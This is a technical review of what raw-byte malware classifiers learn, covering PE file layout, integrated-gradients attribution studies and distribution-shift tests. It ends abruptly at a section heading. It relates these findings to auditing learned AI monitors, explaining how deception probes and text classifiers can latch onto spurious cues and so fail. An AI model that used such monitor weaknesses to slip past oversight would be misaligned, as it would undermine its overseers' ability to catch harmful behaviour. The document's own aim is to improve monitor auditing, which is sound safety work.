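# Shortcut features in raw-byte malware classifiers and what they imply for auditing learned AI monitors

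## Raw-byte classifiers, shortcut features and learned monitors

Malware detection means deciding whether a program is harmful, preferably before anyone runs it. Antivirus products long relied on signatures, hand-written rules that each match a small family of known malware. Signatures seldom catch anything new, so researchers and security companies began training machine-learning classifiers on large collections of malware and goodware (benign programs), hoping they would generalise to other files. In most of these systems, experts still decide what information the classifier receives. They write code that measures properties of a program, such as which operating-system functions it imports, and the classifier receives only these measurements, known as engineered features. A raw-byte classifier instead takes the unprocessed bytes of a file as input and outputs a label. Its developers train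 it end to end, from raw input to label, so it has to learn its own features.

*Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known of these classifiers, a neural network called MalConv. It reached an AUC of 0.98 on test files from the same supplier as its training files. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random malicious file above a random benign one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) But nobody chose MalConv's features, so it is hard to know what it relies on. It may have learned something about how malicious programs work, but it may also have learned something about how the files in that collection happened to be put together, in which case its score might not hold on a different collection. The same uncertainty applies to classifiers that watch AI systems for harmful or deceptive behaviour, because developers also train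 those on labelled examples.

### Why researchers wanted to skip the expert features

Engineered features take a lot of work to build and maintain. Raff, Fleshman and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection*, point out that an expert with decades of experience can need weeks to reverse engineer a single program, or work out what it does from its compiled code. Malware authors also adapt, so the list of features needs constant revision. Analysts can instead run the program and watch what it does, but this requires a specially instrumented virtual machine, and some malware detects such machines and changes its behaviour.

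An extractor also has to parse a file to find the program's imports before it can measure them, which can be difficult. Raff, Sylvester and Nicholas (2017), in *Learning the PE Header, Malware Detection with Minimal Domain Knowledge*, note that Windows does not always enforce its own specification for the format and that malware may break it on purpose. When they tried several parsing libraries on malicious files, the results did not always agree.

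Nisi, Graziano and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in the Loader*, later showed that even different versions of Windows apply different rules when loading a program. They studied the loading code in Windows XP, Windows 7 and Windows 10 and wrote down its checks by hand, an average of 269 statements per version. Microsoft's specification requires each section of a program to start at a multiple of a certain number, for example, but doesn't say how to handle files that break this requirement, so the developers of each parser decide for themselves. Nisi and colleagues concluded that there is no single correct way to parse Windows program files.

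A raw-byte classifier needs little or no parsing, so a malformed header cannot make it crash. Its developers could also hope to reuse the design for Android or Linux programs with little extra work. There was also a precedent in image recognition, where networks that learned their own features from pixels had cut the error rate in a standard contest from 25.7% to 17.0%.

Raff and colleagues tried the idea on a small scale in their header study. They gave a network 328 bytes from each file's headers and compared it with decision-tree models that received 115 features parsed from the same bytes. On test files from the supplier of the training data, with malware and goodware weighted equally, the network labelled 83.7% correctly, against 82.3% for the better tree model. The margin was small, but the network was given no information about what the bytes meant. MalConv extended the approach to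 whole files.

### The layout of a Windows program

Windows programs and libraries use the Portable Executable (PE) format. The table describes a typical PE file from start to end, based on Microsoft's specification (2017). The terms for the unused space come from *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025).

| Part | Contents | What Windows does with it |
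|---|---|---|
| DOS header (64 bytes) | The letters "MZ", the position of the PE header, leftover fields from MS-DOS | Reads the two values named here and ignores the rest |
| DOS stub | A tiny MS-DOS program that prints an error message | Never runs it |
| PE header | Processor type, number of sections, creation time, flags | Reads it to check and load the file |
| Optional header | Start address, memory sizes, alignment, checksum, a directory of important tables | Reads most of it; programs must have one despite the name |
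| Section table | Name, size, location and permissions of each section | Ignores the names and uses the rest |
| Sections | Code, data, imported functions, icons and other resources | Loads them into memory |
| Slack bytes | Filler between the content of one section and the start of the next | Has no use for them |
| Overlay | Anything after the last section | Does not load it as part of the program |

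The DOS parts date from a time when a user might try to start a Windows program on a machine without Windows, and today they serve only compatibility. MSDN Magazine, Microsoft's journal for programmers, described only the "MZ" mark and the pointer to the PE header as important values in the DOS header.

Windows checks some other fields only in certain files. One is the checksum in the optional header, a number computed from the rest of the file that can reveal damage. Windows verifies it for drivers, libraries that load at start-up and libraries that load into critical system processes, but it loads an ordinary program even if the checksum is wrong. Section names are only for human readers. Microsoft's tools call the code section ".text" and the Borland linker for years called it "CODE", but Windows treats both the same way.

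Slack bytes arise because each section must start at a multiple of a fixed number of bytes, 512 by default, and a section's content rarely fills its last block. In a core Windows XP library, an example from MSDN Magazine, the code section has 476,760 bytes of content. The next multiple of 512 is 477,184, which leaves 424 bytes of slack.

The end of the file is less clear-cut. The format allows developers to append data after the last section. Some of this data is useful, such as debugging information and the certificates that software publishers use to vouch for their files. Windows does not load a certificate with the program, but security software can verify it and learn who signed the file. Bytes that play no part in running a program can therefore still carry information about where it came from.

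### MalConv

MalConv reads only the first 2 MB (2,097,152 bytes) of a file. As Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019) explain in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, shorter files are padded to that length with an extra symbol, 256, which corresponds to no real byte because byte values run from 0 to 255.

The first layer is an embedding, a table that turns each of the 257 symbols into 8 numbers learned in training. The designers added this step because byte values are not quantities. 80 and 81 are adjacent numbers, but either byte could be a letter, part of an instruction or a pixel in an icon, depending on where it appears.

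The network then divides the file into windows of 500 bytes, laid end to end, and applies 128 filters to each window. A filter is a set of learned weights that yields a high number where the window matches some pattern. MalConv's filters are gated, which means that each consists of two sets of weights, $a_k$ and $b_k$. If $z_t$ stands for the 4,000 numbers that represent window $t$ (500 bytes times 8), the output of filter $k$, leaving out constant terms, is

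$$h_{k,t} = (a_k \cdot z_t)\;\sigma(b_k \cdot z_t)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The second factor works like a valve on the first. A full input has about 4,200 windows, and the next step, global max-pooling, keeps only the highest output of each filter across all of them:

$$m_k = \max_t h_{k,t}$$

At this point, the file has been reduced to 128 numbers. The final fully connected layers turn them into a probability that the file is malware, and the model labels it malware if that probability is 0.5 or above.

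With max-pooling, at most 128 windows, or 64,000 bytes, determine the label of any one file, and their positions in the file have no effect. The designers wanted this because the parts of a program can appear in almost any order, and a telling detail may occur only once, so averaging over all windows would dilute it. However, no filter can relate distant parts of a file to one another. Raff and colleagues illustrate this with ransomware in their 2020 paper. Encryption routines are suspicious, but much less so in a program that never accesses the file system, and the evidence for these two facts may be far apart in the file.

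The original paper gives the network's size as 134,632 trainable parameters, but the 2020 paper gives about a million. The later figure fits the design, because each of the 128 filters has two sets of 4,000 weights, and these alone total 1,024,000.

The training signal matters more for the question of shortcuts. Each file has one label for up to two million inputs, and nothing in training indicates which bytes make the file malicious. The designers also tried training on short random chunks, giving each chunk the label of its whole file. Those networks reached accuracies of up to 95%, but often fell to between 65% and 80% on new data. They had memorised the ordinary code that any program needs, which makes up most of a malicious file. Access to the whole file reduces that problem, but any pattern that separates malicious files from benign ones still lowers the training error, even if it is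 unrelated to malice.

Training MalConv on two million files took a month on a machine with eight graphics processors, so many later studies examine smaller versions. Demetrio et al. and Perasso et al. both used pretrained copies that read 1 MB. Others widened the windows from 500 to 512 bytes because compiled code tends to align on powers of two.

### The FireEye network

The other network that recurs in this literature comes from the security company FireEye, and Coull and Gardner (2019) describe it in *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification*. It reads much less of each file, only the first 100 KB, and processes it in more stages. It again uses a padding symbol for shorter files, and its embedding has 10 numbers per symbol.

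Five convolutional layers follow, with a pooling step after each. The first has 96 filters, each 11 bytes wide, that move along the file one byte at a time, giving 102,390 positions. Eleven bytes can hold part of a function name or a few machine instructions. Each later layer combines the outputs of the one before, so the network can build larger patterns from smaller ones, whereas MalConv can only detect patterns that fit within a single window.

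Coull and Gardner also used far more data, with training sets of 7.27 million and 15.62 million files. They tested on files strictly newer than the training files, and the best of their three models reached an AUC of 0.98. Because the two networks differ in depth, reach and training data, it is hard to attribute a difference in what they learned to any one of these.

### What counts as a shortcut feature

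In this field a shortcut feature is one that meets three conditions:

1. It predicts the label in the training data.
2. Domain knowledge gives no reason to expect a stable link between the feature and what the label means.
3. The model uses it.

Perasso and colleagues study much the same thing, which they call spurious correlations. These are features that strongly influence a model's decisions even though people who know the file format consider them irrelevant.

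Each condition needs different evidence. Anyone with the training data can measure how well a feature predicts the label. To find out whether the model uses the feature, a researcher has to change the input and observe the output, or compute an attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Most of the disagreement is about stability, which is a judgement about the world outside the data set.

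Slack bytes and the DOS header fields that Windows ignores are easy cases because they do nothing when the program runs. If they help to separate malware from goodware, the likely reason is that the two groups came from different build tools or collections. In a cruder example, researchers for years used training data with goodware from a clean installation of Windows and malware from a public archive. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* recounts that models trained on such data learned a pattern that was real in the data but identified files as "from Microsoft" instead of "benign".

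It is harder to judge whether the PE and optional headers are shortcut features. Demetrio and colleagues found that MalConv relies mostly on file headers and took this as a sign of spurious learning. But analysts use headers too. PE-Miner, an earlier system, classified programs from 189 expert-chosen features of this kind, 73 of them about the libraries a program imports. Coull and Gardner regard an invalid checksum as a useful feature because a large fraction of malware has one, though it is harmless in itself.

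Reliance on headers does not by itself show that a model has learned a shortcut, because some header fields are more informative than others. The import table lists operating-system functions that the program can call, so it bears on behaviour. A valid certificate ties the file to a publisher. It is less obvious why the flag that marks a file as a library should keep tracking malice, yet it was the most important feature in one of the tree models in the header study by Raff and colleagues. Its importance may reflect little more than how many libraries the malicious and benign samples happened to include. The checksum is an intermediate case, since careless or unusual build tools are a plausible cause of the correlation, but malware authors can change their tools.

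### Learned monitors

A learned monitor is a classifier trained on labelled examples to flag harmful or deceptive inputs, outputs or internal states of an AI system. For example, a developer might collect requests for help with a weapon alongside ordinary requests, train a classifier to tell them apart, and have it stop or report anything that scores above a threshold. Many learned monitors read text. A language model that only follows written instructions to look for misconduct is not a learned monitor, because a person wrote its criteria.

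Learned monitors resemble raw-byte classifiers in how they are trained. A label often covers a whole conversation without identifying which words made it harmful. The harmful and harmless examples may also come from different sources. If hired testers wrote one set and customers wrote the other, the two will differ in length, tone and formatting as well as harmfulness, and a classifier can use any of these differences to lower its training error.

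### Activation probes

Some monitors read the inside of a language model instead of its text. As the model processes a passage, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). These are its activations. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on them, often no more than a weighted sum. With $h$ for the activations at one layer, a linear probe computes

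$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

and training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, while the language model stays as it is. To build a probe for deception, a researcher could record activations while the model gives honest answers and while it gives dishonest ones, and fit $w$ to separate the two sets. Probes are cheap to run because the model has already computed $h$.

The formula is simple, but it doesn't show what a probe detects. The weights $w$ define a direction in activation space, and training selects any direction that separates the examples. If every dishonest answer in the training set followed an instruction to lie, a probe that detects the instruction would do as well in training as one that detects the lie.

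### Sparse autoencoders

A single number in $h$ rarely has a meaning that people can name, because the model spreads each concept over many of them and uses each of them for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In a common version the encoder computes $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activations as $\hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$. Training minimises

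$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises activity in the features, and a larger $\lambda$ makes them sparser.

SAE training uses no labels, so the features are unnamed. To describe a feature, researchers look at the passages on which it is most active and guess what they have in common, or have another language model do so. Some features get a convincing description, such as "text in French", but others do not. The reconstruction is also imperfect, so the features miss some of what $h$ contained. SAEs appeal to auditors because they can translate a probe's direction into a list of features with descriptions. If a probe for deception relied mainly on a feature for formal punctuation, an auditor would have reason to distrust the probe.

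### Inspection and behavioural testing

An auditor can check whether a classifier depends on a shortcut by testing its outputs or by examining what it has learned. Behavioural testing means running the classifier on chosen inputs and counting its errors. The informative tests introduce a distribution shift, which is a difference between the training data and the data the classifier is later used on. For example, a held-out-source test uses data from a source that contributed nothing to training. A large drop in accuracy shows that something the classifier relied on did not carry over to the new data, but it does not identify what. A good result applies only to the kinds of shift the auditor tested.

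Audit by inspection means examining attributions, the patterns a filter responds to, the weights of a probe or SAE features. In principle, it could expose a shortcut before anyone finds data on which the shortcut fails, and it could identify the feature responsible. But the auditor has to interpret these outputs to recognise the shortcut. An attribution for a raw-byte classifier is a list of scores for numbered bytes, so Coull and Gardner ran each file through a PE parser and a disassembler, which turns machine code into readable instructions, and matched the high-scoring bytes to header fields, function names and code. They needed a parser to find out what the detector had learned, even though end-to-end training had made one unnecessary for building it.

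## Attribution studies: which bytes malware detectors respond to

Most of the evidence about what raw-byte classifiers learn comes from attribution, which traces a classifier's output back to particular bytes. Four studies between 2017 and 2025 applied it to MalConv or the FireEye network. Both networks respond to program code and to parts of the file that don't affect what the program does, but the studies differ on the proportions. Three of the four used a form of integrated gradients, and part of the difference comes from choices that this method leaves to its users.

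### Integrated gradients

A simple way to score an input is to take the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when that input changes slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how this can fail with a function of one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets a score of zero even though it alone raised the output. A malware detector that is already nearly certain has the same problem, because no small change to a single byte moves its output much.

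Integrated gradients instead compares the input with a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of any signal. The method follows a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and averages the gradients along the way. For a model $F$, the attribution of input $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

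As $\alpha$ grows from 0 to 1, the baseline turns into the input along a straight line. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the factor in front of it is the distance that input $i$ covers. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, the whole change in output.

The attributions always add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. To see why, let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output at each point on the line. By the chain rule, its slope is

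$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0) = F(x) - F(x')$ on the left and the sum of the attributions on the right.

A linear model shows this with numbers. Suppose that

$$F = 0.1 + 0.2x_1 + 0.05x_2 - 0.1x_3$$

and that the input is (2, 4, 1), so the output is 0.6. With a baseline of (0, 0, 0), the output starts at 0.1. The gradients of a linear model never change, so each attribution is just a weight times a distance: 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1. They add up to 0.5, the difference between 0.6 and 0.1. If the baseline is (0, 4, 0) instead, the output starts at 0.3 and the attributions are 0.4, 0 and −0.1. The second input has lost all its credit, although neither the model nor the input has changed.

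A computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the exact value. They advise users to check that the attributions add up to approximately the difference between the model's outputs at the two ends of the line.

Because byte values are not quantities, researchers apply the method to the embedding, which produces several attributions per byte. To get one score per byte, Demetrio and colleagues averaged MalConv's eight attributions, while Coull and Gardner added up the FireEye network's ten. The points between baseline and input are blends of two embeddings and match no real byte, so the network was not trained on anything like them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026), lists artificial inputs of this general kind among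 the common causes of misleading attributions.

### An empty file as the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image for an image classifier. The equivalent for a program is less obvious. Demetrio and colleagues considered a file of zero bytes and an empty file, which MalConv receives as only padding. MalConv gave the file of zeros a 20% probability of being malware, although it contained no program. The empty file produced no such response, so they used it as the baseline.

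If the baseline were the file of zeros, the attributions for a program that scores 0.9 would add up to only 0.7. Every zero byte in the program would also receive an attribution of zero, because it would match the baseline. Compilers commonly fill slack with zeros, so this baseline would have hidden most of the influence of slack bytes.

The empty file has a different drawback as a baseline. Every real byte differs from the padding symbol, so even bytes that are identical in all programs can receive a non-zero attribution. For example, all Windows programs start with the letters "MZ", so these letters cannot help separate malware from goodware. They may still receive an attribution, because replacing padding with "MZ" may change the network's output. A non-zero attribution relative to an empty file therefore shows that a byte affects the output, but not that the network uses it to tell the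 two classes apart.

### Activation maps of MalConv

The first study, *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, introduced MalConv and used a simpler attribution method that needs no baseline. It adapted class activation maps, which are used in image recognition to mark the areas of a picture that contribute most to a label. MalConv keeps only the highest output of each of its 128 filters, so the map for a program is a list of at most 128 windows, each 500 bytes long. The sign of a window's contribution shows whether it counted towards malware or goodware.

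The designers made these maps for 224 programs from a different source than the training data. They used a PE parser to find which part of the file each window came from. The table groups their counts.

| Part of the file | Marks towards malware | Marks towards goodware |
|---|---|---|
| PE header | 15,871 (60.5%) | 11,183 (58.0%) |
| Code (".text" and "CODE") | 3,493 (13.3%) | 2,919 (15.1%) |
| Resources, such as icons | 3,315 (12.6%) | 2,653 (13.8%) |
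| Data (".data" and ".rdata") | 1,052 (4.0%) | 666 (3.5%) |
| "UPX1" | 697 (2.7%) | 596 (3.1%) |
| All parts, including others | 26,232 | 19,290 |

MalConv's designers considered it an improvement that about 40% of the model's marks fell outside the PE header, including some in code. Earlier models for the same data, which counted byte n-grams (short strings of consecutive bytes), had taken almost all their information from the header. The designers were also encouraged by the marks in the "UPX1" section, which indicates that a program was compressed with UPX, a common packing tool. Malware authors often pack their programs to hinder analysis, but so do many legitimate developers, and detectors easily learn to equate packed with malicious. Some of MalConv's marks in this section pointed towards malicious and others towards benign, which suggests that it may have avoided this mistake.

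Still, 60% is a heavy concentration, because a header usually fills only a few of the thousands of windows in a large file. The counts also give decisive and marginal windows equal weight. They total about 203 per file, but the method can select at most 128 windows, so some windows must have been counted more than once, perhaps because they overlapped two parts of the file or appeared in the maps for both labels.

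The size of the windows is a bigger obstacle to finding shortcuts. A single 500-byte window at the start of a file can contain the whole DOS header and most of the PE and optional headers, so an activation map cannot separate the bytes that the operating system ignores from those it uses.

### Bytes that Windows ignores

Integrated gradients gives every byte its own score. Demetrio and colleagues applied it to the copy of MalConv published with EMBER, a public data set for training malware detectors. In their example of a malicious program, many bytes of the DOS header scored towards malware and others towards goodware. They argued that none of these bytes should matter, since Windows reads only two values there and the rest is the same in every program.

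This argument is weaker than it looks because the scores have two possible explanations. If the bytes are the same in every program, they cannot help separate the classes, and their scores may only reflect the contrast with an empty file. If they vary, for example because some build tools write a different DOS header, the network may have learned a shortcut. Demetrio and colleagues also found that changing only ignored header bytes could change the network's label. This confirms that the bytes influence the output, but it fits both explanations, because an unusual value that was absent from the training data can also affect the output.

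They then added up the scores in each part of the file. According to the paper's abstract, MalConv learns no meaningful characteristic from the data and code sections, and according to the introduction, it almost ignores them. In the body, however, they write that the code section has a large impact on the classification, and their bar chart shows a large share for it and a larger one for the PE and optional headers. This supports the finding that headers outweigh code in their example, but not that the network disregards code.

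Most of that header weight also falls on fields that Windows uses, so it is not all evidence of shortcuts.

### Features that analysts recognise

Coull and Gardner tried to identify the features themselves and not just their location. They trained three versions of the FireEye network:

- one on 7.27 million files from five months of 2016, half of them malware
- one on 15.62 million files from two years, 20% of them malware
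- one on the same 15.62 million files with dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorisation

Surprisingly, the best AUC, 0.98, came from the first version. The second reached 0.96 and the third only 0.87.

The analysis began with the embedding, where bytes that the network treats as interchangeable end up close together. In the first version, 13 of the 257 symbols stood apart. The symbols that stood apart in both the first and second versions included the letters "e", "o" and "t" and the first byte of a common function-call instruction. This suggested that the network had learned to use both text and code.

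Next, Coull and Gardner recorded the 100 strongest responses of the first layer in each of 4,000 files. In malware, the first version's responses clustered near the start of the file, where the headers are, while the dropout version's were more spread out. They then disassembled six files from the NotPetya, WannaCry and BadRabbit ransomware outbreaks to see what the filters responded to. Some filters matched fragments of the names of imported functions, including encryption functions. Others matched instructions that prepare and make function calls. Both are clearly connected to behaviour. But the busiest filter in the dropout version responded only to filler between sections, which is hard to explain except as a shortcut or a marker of file layout.

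Finally, they measured how much each byte contributed to the overall score, using a variant of integrated gradients called GradientSHAP. It starts from many real files, drawn at random from the 4,000, instead of one empty file, and averages the results. The attributions therefore reflect how a program differs from other programs, so a byte that is the same in all of them, such as the "M" in "MZ", gets an attribution of zero.

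Several of the highest-scoring features were ones that analysts already use:

- a checksum set to zero, which counted towards malware in the first two versions
- the absence of the table that points to a publisher's certificate
- tables of imported and exported functions that belong to a second program hidden inside the first
- the names of certain imported functions, such as one that opens a web address and one that installs a system service

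In the dropout version, a non-zero checksum counted towards goodware instead. The instruction patterns from the first layer did not appear among the important features of the whole network, so the network seems to have relied on code less than the first-layer results suggested.

Coull and Gardner concluded that a deep network with enough training data can learn features much like those that experts design. Their evidence shows that this can happen, but not how often, because the named features come from six ransomware files. Analysts also have to guess what a feature represents. For example, the attribution shows that the four bytes of the checksum field contributed to the score, and an analyst infers that the network has learned to detect an invalid checksum.

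### The Rich header

In several ransomware files, the strongest evidence for goodware came from the Rich header, an undocumented block that Microsoft's linker inserts before the PE header. (A linker combines compiled pieces of code into a finished program.) The block lists build details, such as the linker's version. This result was puzzling at first because the linker encrypts the block with a key that varies from program to program, so its contents look random and the network should not be able to learn anything from them.

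Coull and Gardner suspect that the network detects only whether the block exists, using the fixed text "Rich" that follows it. If so, the network is indirectly identifying programs made with Microsoft's tools. They think this helps because much malware is made with other tools, such as Delphi. They called this a hypothesis in their conference slides and did not test it by removing the block and rerunning the network.

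This feature is arguably useful. Experts often include the linker and its version when they engineer features for detectors, and malware authors do have habits in their choice of tools. But the linker has little to do with what a program does, and an author can switch to another one without changing the program's purpose. In the files that Coull and Gardner examined, the feature counted as evidence that ransomware was benign.

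A later experiment suggests that the link between build tools and malice depends heavily on the training data. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, left all benign programs from one Microsoft toolchain out of MalConv's training data. The network then gave many of these programs high malware scores, and Canale concluded that it had learned to recognise toolchains. In FireEye's data, by contrast, a trace of Microsoft's linker counted towards goodware. The Rich header is thus a useful feature while the mix of tools stays as it was in training, but becomes a shortcut when that mix changes.

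### Code and filler in two networks

None of this work measured how much a detector relies on features that experts consider irrelevant. Bose, Barao and Liu also studied MalConv in 2020. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025) describes their approach as combining gradient analysis, interpolation between samples and correlations between filters. Perasso and colleagues cite their study and the one by Demetrio and colleagues as evidence of useless features that may make detectors less robust, but point out that neither study quantified these features.

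Perasso and colleagues ran integrated gradients on 420 programs. Of these, 210 were malicious, with 30 from each of seven types such as ransomware and keyloggers, and 210 were benign, all from the system folder of a new Windows 11 installation. They tested MalConv and a copy of the FireEye network, both trained on EMBER. They used an empty file as the baseline and computed gradients at 50 points on the line between it and each program.

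For each program, they calculated the share of the attribution that fell in a region $R$. If $a_i$ stands for the attributions, this share is

$$r_R = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} a_i^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}$$

They did this for the DOS header, the slack bytes, the overlay and the code section, and averaged the shares over all programs in each class. Malware often has no code section with the usual name, so they counted the first section marked as executable as the code section. The last two columns of the table follow from their figures by subtraction.

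| Network and class | DOS header | Slack | Overlay | Code | Rest of the file | Code minus DOS header, slack and overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, goodware | 0.049 | 0.257 | 0 | 0.539 | 0.155 | 0.233 |
| MalConv, malware | 0.071 | 0.091 | 0 | 0.511 | 0.327 | 0.350 |
| FireEye network, goodware | 0.023 | 0.408 | 0 | 0.480 | 0.089 | 0.049 |
| FireEye network, malware | 0.027 | 0.112 | 0 | 0.553 | 0.308 | 0.414 |

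Code has the largest share in every row, but on goodware the FireEye network's split is nearly even, with 0.480 for code and 0.431 for the DOS header and slack combined. On malware, code's share is 0.553 and the combined share falls to 0.139, with nearly all of that fall in slack.

Perasso and colleagues also combined the two classes into one score per network, 0.294 for MalConv and 0.250 for the FireEye network. The classes are equally large, so each score should be the average of that network's values in the last column, but those averages are 0.291 and 0.232, respectively. The combined score also obscures the main result. For malware, the FireEye network relies on code more clearly than MalConv does, but for goodware it does so much less clearly. Which network ranks higher therefore depends on which kind of file a user cares about.

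The high slack figures for goodware may be specific to Microsoft's system files. Microsoft built all 210 of them, probably with similar tools, and programs from other publishers may have different filler. It is therefore unknown whether the average of 0.408 would hold for ordinary benign software. The networks did not learn the pattern from these files, which were used only for the analysis.

Perasso and colleagues did not correct for the size of the regions either. This favours code, because a long code section has more bytes that can contribute. Slack is usually short. At the default alignment, a section can have at most 511 bytes of it, so a program with six sections has at most about 3 KB, or 3% of what the FireEye network reads. If the benign files had similarly little slack, it carried far more weight per byte than code did. The networks also cut off long files. Of the 420 programs,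 283 exceed the FireEye network's 100 KB limit and 100 exceed MalConv's 1 MB limit, so some of their code was left out of the calculation.

Truncation may explain some of the zeros for the overlay, which comes at the end of a file, but it cannot explain all of them, because MalConv read 320 of the programs in full. Perhaps few of those had an overlay, but Perasso and colleagues do not report how many did.

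### Why the studies disagree

Demetrio and colleagues found that MalConv responds more to headers than to code, while Perasso and colleagues attributed more than half of its response to code. Both studies examined 1 MB versions of MalConv trained on EMBER and used the same baseline, so neither the architecture nor the baseline can explain the disagreement.

The two studies counted different regions. The PE and optional headers had the largest total in the earlier study, and Demetrio and colleagues treated the weight on headers as a warning sign. Perasso and colleagues did not report these headers separately and left them out of their total for spurious features. The headers fall under their "rest of the file" column, along with data, imports and resources, and that whole column is at most 0.327.

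The two groups also added up the attributions differently. Demetrio and colleagues summed them with their signs, so that evidence for malware and evidence for goodware in the same region cancel out. Perasso and colleagues squared them first, which removes the signs and gives a few large values more weight than many small ones. Suppose a header has two bytes with attributions of +0.30 and −0.25, and a code section has 20 bytes with +0.02 each. The same 22 numbers then support opposite conclusions:

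| Way of adding up | Header | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sum with signs | 11% | 89% |
| Sum of absolute values | 58% | 42% |
| Sum of squares | 95% | 5% |

In this invented case, squaring increases the header's share, so it would widen the gap between the two studies, not explain it. In real files, squaring could widen or narrow the gap, depending on how much the evidence in each region cancels out and how concentrated it is. Applying both calculations to the same files would show which happens. Squaring also removes the signs, so slack's squared share of 0.408 shows that slack moved the score, but not whether it moved it towards goodware.

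Coull and Gardner also attributed their better-looking results, compared with those of Demetrio and colleagues, to their deeper network and the amount of training data. They thought MalConv's single filter layer and global pooling had kept it from learning meaningful features. The later figures from Perasso and colleagues offer a partial check, because they come from both networks on the same files. The deeper network relied no less on filler, with a higher slack share than MalConv for both malware and goodware. But this copy was trained on EMBER rather than FireEye's own files, so the training data may still explain why Coull and Gardner's results looked better. The choice of baseline may also explain it, since a baseline of real files gives no credit to bytes that all programs share, while an empty-file baseline does.

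Some disagreement would probably remain even if everyone used the same network and files. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. One reason is that the methods measure different things. *The Road Less Traveled* (Brosolo, Vinod P and Conti, 2025) compares three methods on a network that classifies malware from pictures of its bytes. An activation map highlights areas that raise the network's confidence, but does not show what would happen without them. Occlusion covers one area at a time and records the change in the prediction. SHAP changes many groups of pixels in different combinations and averages the effects. An area can therefore rank high on one measure and low on another without either being wrong.

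### What attribution leaves open

All four studies divide a file into regions, but one region can contain several features. In the code section, for example, compilers add standard start-up routines to the instructions that the programmer wrote. These routines differ between compilers, so a network could identify the toolchain from the code section as easily as from the Rich header. Perasso and colleagues counted all attribution to code as a good sign, so they may have underestimated reliance on shortcuts.

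Attribution also gives each input a separate score, even when the model's decision depends on a combination. For example, a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers gives 0 for a baseline of (0, 0) and 1 for an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits the whole increase to the first input, while another well-founded method credits half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this case and consider the choice between the methods somewhat subjective. They also acknowledge that integrated gradients does not reveal how inputs interact or what logic the network follows. For ransomware, the attributions could highlight both the encryption code and the file access without showing that the detector's decision depends on having both.

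Incorrect attributions are also hard to identify. If a detector appears to rely on a meaningless byte, either the detector or the attribution method may be at fault. Changing the highest-scoring bytes to see whether the output changes may not settle the question, because the altered file may be unlike anything in the training data, and that alone could change the output. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could separate these possibilities, so they defended their method by its mathematical properties instead.

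Perasso and colleagues picked the DOS header, slack and overlay in advance because they suspected them, and they think the networks very likely learned other spurious correlations elsewhere. Attribution can turn up a candidate that nobody had in mind, as it did with the Rich header, though it took a reverse engineer to make sense of that result. One such find does not establish how reliably the method exposes unsuspected shortcuts.

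Even a correct attribution describes only one model's response to one file. A zero checksum would receive the same attribution score whether or not malware authors keep producing invalid checksums. To estimate how stable a feature is, researchers have to test the detector on files from other sources and later years.

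## Tests on new sources, later years and altered files

A shortcut feature depends on how a particular data set was assembled. If a detector relies on one, its accuracy should fall on files from another source or a later year, where the pattern may no longer hold. Its output should also change when someone alters bytes that don't affect what the program does. Researchers have run all of these tests on malware detectors and often found large losses in accuracy. It is hard to tell how much of a loss comes from shortcuts, because new files differ from old ones in many other ways.

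### Goodware from Windows installations

In *An Investigation of Byte N-Gram Features for Malware Classification* (2016), Raff, Zak and colleagues first collected data as most earlier researchers had. Their malware came from VirusShare, a public archive. Nearly all of their goodware came from Windows installations, which supplied 268,236 training files, compared with 1,195 from other sources. They trained classifiers on the byte n-grams in each file.

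These classifiers did well in cross-validation, where researchers repeatedly set aside part of the data for testing and train on the rest, but they did poorly on new data. The likely reason is that Microsoft's programs have many traits in common besides being harmless, such as the company's name in their version information. In this collection, any such trait separates goodware from malware almost perfectly. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* describes this "from Microsoft" shortcut.

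Cross-validation could not expose the problem because the test files had the same origin as the training files. As a precaution, Raff and colleagues trained on goodware from Windows XP, 7 and 10 and kept Windows 8 for testing, so that no version of Windows appeared in both sets. It was too weak because Windows 8 also comes from Microsoft, so the shortcut works there too.

### Group A and Group B

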